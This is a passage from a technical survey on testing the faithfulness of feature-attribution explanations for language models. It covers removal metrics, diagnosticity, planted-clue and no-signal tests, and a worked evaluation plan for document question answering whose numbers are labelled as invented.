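Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also propose *answerability* as a substitute for human judgements of plausibility. They give a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the half of a prompt's words that an explanation ranks highest and ask it to complete the sentence. On the Known prompts, it gave the right answer for 51% of the explanations from occlusion, 45% of those from Noiser and 39% of those from LIME. Known contains sentences such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", and the larger model probably knows many of the facts already, so a name alone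 may be enough for it to answer correctly. Answerability therefore measures whether the words let a well-informed reader identify the answer, not whether the original model used them.

### Instruction-tuned models

Newer studies use instruction-tuned models but mostly keep the older tests. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. It sets the embeddings of either the most important tokens or all the other tokens to zero, then records the probability of the correct next token. These are the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests with a different target. That target suits factual sentences with a one-word answer. An open-ended reply has no single correct next token, so researchers have to explain the token the model chose.

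Contrastive attribution does not guarantee good results on these models either. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used contrastive versions of all their attribution methods, with the second most likely label as the foil. On IMDb film reviews, the instruction-tuned Gemma model changed its answer after an average of 41–42% of the tokens were replaced with fluent alternatives when the best method chose the tokens, and 45–46% when they were chosen at random. These averages include reviews whose label never changed. On AG-News articles, no method consistently beat random choice. Both were classification tasks, where the label is the next word, so the results may differ for ordinary text.

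In long replies, as in summaries, the model's own earlier words can hide the influence of the prompt. Walker and Ewetz's attribution graphs trace this indirect influence between sentences rather than single tokens. Researchers running word-level tests should at least state whether they keep the earlier part of the reply fixed.

### A recommended setting for language modelling

One way to test explanations on long texts is to select tokens with the rule above, keep the last 32 tokens intact in every test, and remove sentences from the earlier text, then phrases within the most important sentences. Useful baselines are random selections of the same length and a simple explanation that always chooses the most recent removable text. An attribution method that can't beat the second baseline may reflect only that recent words tend to matter.

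The target should be the token that the model predicted. A good foil is the token it would have predicted from the last 32 tokens alone, because the contrast isolates what the wider context added. If the two are the same, the foil should be the second most likely token given the full text. Researchers should choose the foil before running any attribution method and show it to any annotators who provide highlights.

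Evaluations should report both the change in the target's share of the pair's total probability and the Hellinger distance over the whole vocabulary. The share is easy to interpret but covers only one choice. The distance covers every possible next token, but it also registers changes that don't matter, such as a shift between synonyms. Evaluations should also divide each measure by its value when all the removable text is gone.

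In the novel example, suppose that removing the sentence that introduces Edith changes the probabilities of "Edith", "him" and "her" to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. With "him" as the foil, Edith's share of the pair falls from 0.89 to 0.18, which is 80% of the largest possible drop. The Hellinger distance is 0.54, which is 73% of the 0.74 measured when only the last 32 tokens remain. By both measures, this sentence provides most of what the wider context contributes.

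An evaluation should also include a separate set of prompts with planted distractors. The decisive word should be more than 32 tokens before the answer, and the distractor should be about as long as the relevant text and similar in style. The set should include only prompts where the model gives the same answer with and without the distractor. Every method should get the same number of tokens, and a rationale should count as correct only if it includes the decisive word and nothing from the distractor.

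## Checking an extended metric before relying on it

Nobody knows the true explanation of a real model's output, so researchers can't check a faithfulness metric against it. Comparing metrics with each other doesn't validate them either, because they often disagree. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explanations of one model's prediction for the film-review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation was the worst by sufficiency but the best by the share of words that had to be removed before the predicted label changed.

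Before relying on a metric for a new task, a researcher should try it on cases where part of the right answer is known.

### Planting a clue

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made models depend on clues of the researchers' own choosing. They took two film-review datasets and one of toxic comments, and enlarged each by 20% with examples in which invented tokens determined the label. They used three kinds of clue:

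- **Single token:** one token marks each label.
- **Token in context:** the marker counts only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the same two tokens always appear, and their order determines the label.

For the two harder clues, they also added single special tokens to ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that a token's presence alone did not reveal the label.

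Two tests confirmed that the models used the clues. On new examples containing a clue, models trained on the enlarged data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in these examples revealed the label. On ordinary test data, the planted clues lowered accuracy by an average of at most 0.6 points.

A faithful explanation should rank the planted tokens first. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one for the single-token clue and the top two for the others.

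| Method | LSTM, single token, SST-2 | LSTM, token in context, IMDb | BERT, single token, SST-2 | BERT, token in context, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient size | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Gradient × input worked perfectly for the LSTM with the simplest clue but poorly with a harder one, and it worked poorly for BERT with both clues. A method that finds one kind of clue in one model may therefore miss another kind, or miss the same kind in another model.

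Bastings and colleagues tested explanation methods, but researchers can use the same data to test a metric. For BERT, a good metric should score gradient size above gradient × input. Passing this test is necessary but not enough, because a planted token is unusually clean evidence. A metric that passes may still fail when a document states the same fact twice.

### Telling a better explanation from a random one

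Chan and colleagues propose a test that works on unmodified models. They define the *diagnosticity* of a metric F as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

To estimate it, they need pairs in which u is very likely the better explanation. They produce u with an attribution method picked at random from six: LIME, deleting one word at a time, and four gradient variants. They produce v by giving every token a random score. They build 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets (two of film reviews and one of news topics) and two models (BERT and a small convolutional network, or CNN).

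| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| correlation of importance with confidence as words are added back | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| correlation of importance with the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
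| whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last metric scores far below 50% because of ties. Removing one word seldom changes the label, so both explanations usually score zero, and Chan and colleagues count the tie as a failure to prefer the better one. If a tie counted as half a success, the 8.1% would rise to at most 54%, which is still little better than guessing.

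The estimate assumes that u is the better explanation. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds with probability above 95% for every pair, the estimate is off by less than 5 percentage points, apart from sampling error. But nobody can measure that probability, and Hooker and colleagues found three gradient-based methods that did no better than random on images. Two of the six methods also work by altering the input, which may favour removal tests. Finally, distinguishing explanations from random scores is an easy test, so a metric that does so 77% of the time may still be unable to rank two serious methods.

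Diagnosticity measured on one task may not carry over to another. Zhao and Aletras compared soft and ordinary removal scores and found that the task affected diagnosticity more than the choice of attribution method did. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* cites Chan and colleagues' results to justify using comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but it applies these metrics to question answering and to models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, neither of which Chan and colleagues tested.

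#### Explanations in sentences

Random scores have no obvious counterpart for explanations written in sentences, since random text would be too easy to reject. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by changing a model's stored facts. They give one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is a faithful explanation only for the first. They call this test *Causal Diagnosticity* and use it for fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that take several reasoning steps.

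Six metrics were tested on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with ties counted as half. Filler Tokens, which replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and records how far its confidence falls, performed best overall. It scored between 0.56 and 0.89 and was the only metric significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. Recording the change in confidence was important. On fact-checking with Qwen, the continuous version scored 0.83, while a version that recorded only whether the answer changed scored exactly 0.50. The analogy results are unreliable because the models often didn't adopt the false facts.

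The rule for ties can also change the conclusion. Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures in an earlier version of their paper, and simulatability scored no more than 0.08 on any task. With the new rule it scores about 0.50, so it is uninformative but not systematically wrong.

### Testing on a model with nothing to explain

A metric should also find little in data that contains little signal. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless 20-token sequences with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another mixed full stops with "table" and "the", and a third put different punctuation marks in random order. No word or position could predict the label, and the models did no better than chance.

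The attribution methods still had strong position biases. Kamp and colleagues recorded the position of each explanation's top token and measured how far these positions were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. For ModernBERT on the full stops and commas, the distance was 0.07 for LIME but 0.66 for simple gradients, which were strongly biased towards the start of the sequence.

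They then ran two removal tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, on the third dataset, using only the top token as the rationale. The paper's prose swaps the descriptions of the two tests, but its formulas are standard. For all six attribution methods and both models, comprehensiveness was between 0 and 0.01 and sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0. These scores correctly show that no single token mattered much. But simple gradients scored about zero on both tests, like most of the other methods, so neither test revealed the bias of simple gradients.

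This is partly unavoidable, because a removal test cannot distinguish between rankings if no removal changes the output. Sufficiency would also be zero in that case, which normally counts as excellent, so a zero score means little without the null difference. Checking the null difference is especially useful for normalised scores, which are unstable when it is close to zero.

Kamp and colleagues also tested for position bias in models that had learned their task. They combined three sentences that each described a cause and its effect, and presented them in all six orders. Unbiased explanations should point to each position a third of the time, but BERT's pointed to the last sentence more often. This could be a fault of the attribution methods, or BERT may rely more on later sentences, in which case the explanations are faithful.

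### The circularity objection

Leave-one-out attribution and comprehensiveness both delete words and record how the output changes. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that a removal test such as comprehensiveness is therefore just another attribution method, and that using it to evaluate an attribution method measures how similar the two are, not whether either is faithful.

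They demonstrated this with leave-one-out and two other attribution methods on BERT sentiment predictions. Marg averages the model's output over words that BERT suggests as replacements. HEDGE scores a phrase by covering the rest of the sentence with padding tokens. Each method came first when the test altered the text in much the same way as the method did:

| Method | Important words deleted | Important words replaced by BERT's suggestions | Unimportant words covered with padding |
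|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

*Higher is better in every column. Bold marks the best score.*

Matched scalarizers in summarisation gave a similar advantage. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use removal tests to compare attribution methods at all. Their results allow a milder conclusion, since HEDGE came last under both deletion and replacement. It came first only when the test altered the unimportant words, which measures something different and closer to sufficiency.

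Ju and colleagues call this mistake a *logic trap* and describe two others. One is to treat human explanations as the truth about a model. The other is to call an attribution method unreliable because it explains two similar sentences differently. The model may have processed the two sentences differently, even if it gave them the same label. With only two labels, even random reasoning would produce the same label half the time.

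#### Optimising the metric directly

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, take the objection to its logical end. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, researchers could simply search for the explanation with the best scores. Hase and colleagues had already searched for explanations that optimise either measure. Zhou and Shah used beam search to find the word ranking with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. These are their results for RoBERTa on film-review sentences:

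| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| deleting one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| gradient size | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search took 4.4 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME. Even when it kept only one partial ranking, it beat LIME in less than a tenth of the time. Zhou and Shah see no reason to use any other method if these two measures define quality.

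The search may exploit quirks of the two formulas, so Zhou and Shah also scored its explanations on four other metrics. Its explanations required removing the fewest words to change the label (25.2% on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME), but they were not the best on the other three metrics. When Zhou and Shah added random noise to the rankings, the search still led on the measures it had optimised. However, most of these metrics also involve removing words, so the results can't resolve the circularity objection.

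Planted clues offer a better answer because, as Zhou and Shah point out, the evaluator knows something the explanation method cannot access, so no method can search for the best score directly. They randomised the labels of film reviews and planted words or sentences that revealed the new label. When only positive reviews contained a planted sentence, direct search ranked 92% of its words at the top, more than any other method. When both labels had their own sentences, the figure was 67%, compared with 72% for LIME. Zhou and Shah suggest that deletion works best when it turns an input into a typical example of the other label. A positive review without its planted sentence looks like a negative one if only positive reviews had planted sentences, but like neither label if both did.

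Gradient size had the worst removal scores of any real method in the table, but it did better on some planted clues. With sentences for both labels, a reader would have to go through 37% of its ranking to find every planted word, compared with at least 59% for the others. The two tests can therefore rank methods differently, but this doesn't prove that the removal scores were wrong, because the planted data required a newly trained model.

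The circularity objection therefore limits what can be concluded from a removal score, but the score is still useful. It correctly measures what happens to the output under one kind of removal, and anyone who only wants to know that can search directly for the explanation with the best score. To claim that one method is more faithful in general, researchers need to show that it succeeds on planted clues and that different removal operators agree. Zhou and Shah also recommend testing whether explanations help people with a real task, such as finding a spurious clue that a model uses, although they cite several studies that cast doubt on whether explanations help.

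### A complete plan for question answering over a document

Suppose a researcher wants to compare explanations for a language model that answers questions about the annual reports of small charities. Each report has about 40 sentences, and each question has four answer options. The numbers in this example are invented, except those from named studies.

In this multiple-choice task, one or two sentences of the document usually contain the answer, and many facts appear in both the summary and the main text. The researcher has left out questions with a "not stated" option, so no answer depends on information being absent. The test removes sentences only from the document, leaving the question and options in place, and the metric tracks the probability of the option the model originally chose.

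The researcher tests the model on 400 questions with and without the document. The model answers 88% correctly with the document and 34% without it. The researcher keeps the 300 questions for which removing the document lowers the model's confidence in its original answer by at least 0.20, and reports excluding the other 100.

Another useful check is to run the model without the question. When Ju and colleagues did this with a BERT model trained on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, 64% of its answers stayed the same. The sentences people highlight to answer the question would be a poor guide to what such a model uses.

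The researcher removes the explanation's top one, two and four sentences and averages the drops in the model's confidence. The researcher runs this test twice, once deleting the sentences and once replacing them with neutral sentences from other documents. The baselines are an empty document, ten random selections of the same number of sentences, and the document's opening sentences.

The researcher plants a clue, such as "The charity's boat is called Heron", at a random position in each of 300 other documents, and asks the model to choose the boat's name from four options. A random draw decides which option is correct. Another sentence lists all four names as ones that members voted on, so the model can't succeed by choosing the only name that appears. Nothing else in the document reveals the answer, so a model that is nearly always right must be using the planted sentence. Without that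 sentence, accuracy should be about 25%. The researcher also makes a second version of each document that includes the fact twice, in different words.

To prepare a model with no signal, the researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on similar questions with randomly shuffled answers. The copy is suitable if its accuracy on new questions is about 25% and its confidence hardly changes when the document is empty.

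Three people answer each question and then highlight every sentence that supports their answer. Sentences that state the same fact count as alternatives. Agreement can be low on this kind of task. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* reports a Krippendorff's α of only 0.29 for the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, although that figure comes from just three shared examples. Here, the researcher measures agreement on 50 questions and will not report overlap scores if α is below 0.50. The highlights are not used to decide whether the removal metric is valid.

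Before testing the metric, the researcher sets four requirements and rejects the metric if it fails any of them under either removal operator. In the planted documents, the better explanation ranks the planted sentences first and the rest at random, while the worse one ranks every sentence at random. For real questions, the researcher compares attributions with random rankings, separately for gradient-based and removal-based methods, and uses the lower of the two results. Ties count as half.

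The table shows the lower of the two operators' results for the preference rates and the higher for the no-signal test. The two metrics are comprehensiveness and one that records only whether the answer changes when the top sentence is removed.

| Test | Requirement | Comprehensiveness | Change of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| prefers the better explanation, fact stated once | at least 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
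| prefers the better explanation, fact stated twice | at least 0.80 | 0.96 | **0.51** |
| highest average score for any method, no-signal model | at most 0.05 | 0.01 | **0.21** |
| prefers attributions to random rankings, real questions | at least 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

*Bold marks a failure. All results are invented.*

Comprehensiveness passes. With 300 pairs, sampling error is about 5 points either way, and its results exceed the required rates by more than that. Sufficiency would have to pass the same tests separately.

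The change-of-answer metric fails two of the four tests. It works when a planted fact appears once, but not when it appears twice. It scores 0.87, compared with 0.97 for comprehensiveness, because a model that has to guess among four options will pick its original answer about a quarter of the time.

The change-of-answer metric fails when a document contains two copies of the sentence that supports the answer. In one such document, the model's confidence is 0.96 with the full text, 0.94 without the first copy, 0.30 without either copy, and 0.28 after two more sentences are removed. Comprehensiveness is (0.02 + 0.66 + 0.68) / 3 = 0.45, compared with 0.01 for a random ranking. But removing only the top sentence leaves the answer unchanged under both rankings, so they tie on the change-of-answer metric.

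With the no-signal model, the metric has a different fault. The model's four options are almost equally likely, so a tiny shift in probability can change the answer even though no sentence matters. Removing more sentences would fix the problem with repeated facts but not this one. If the researcher revises the metric, the new version has to pass all four tests on newly planted documents, because a metric adjusted to fit the old documents could pass without being any better.
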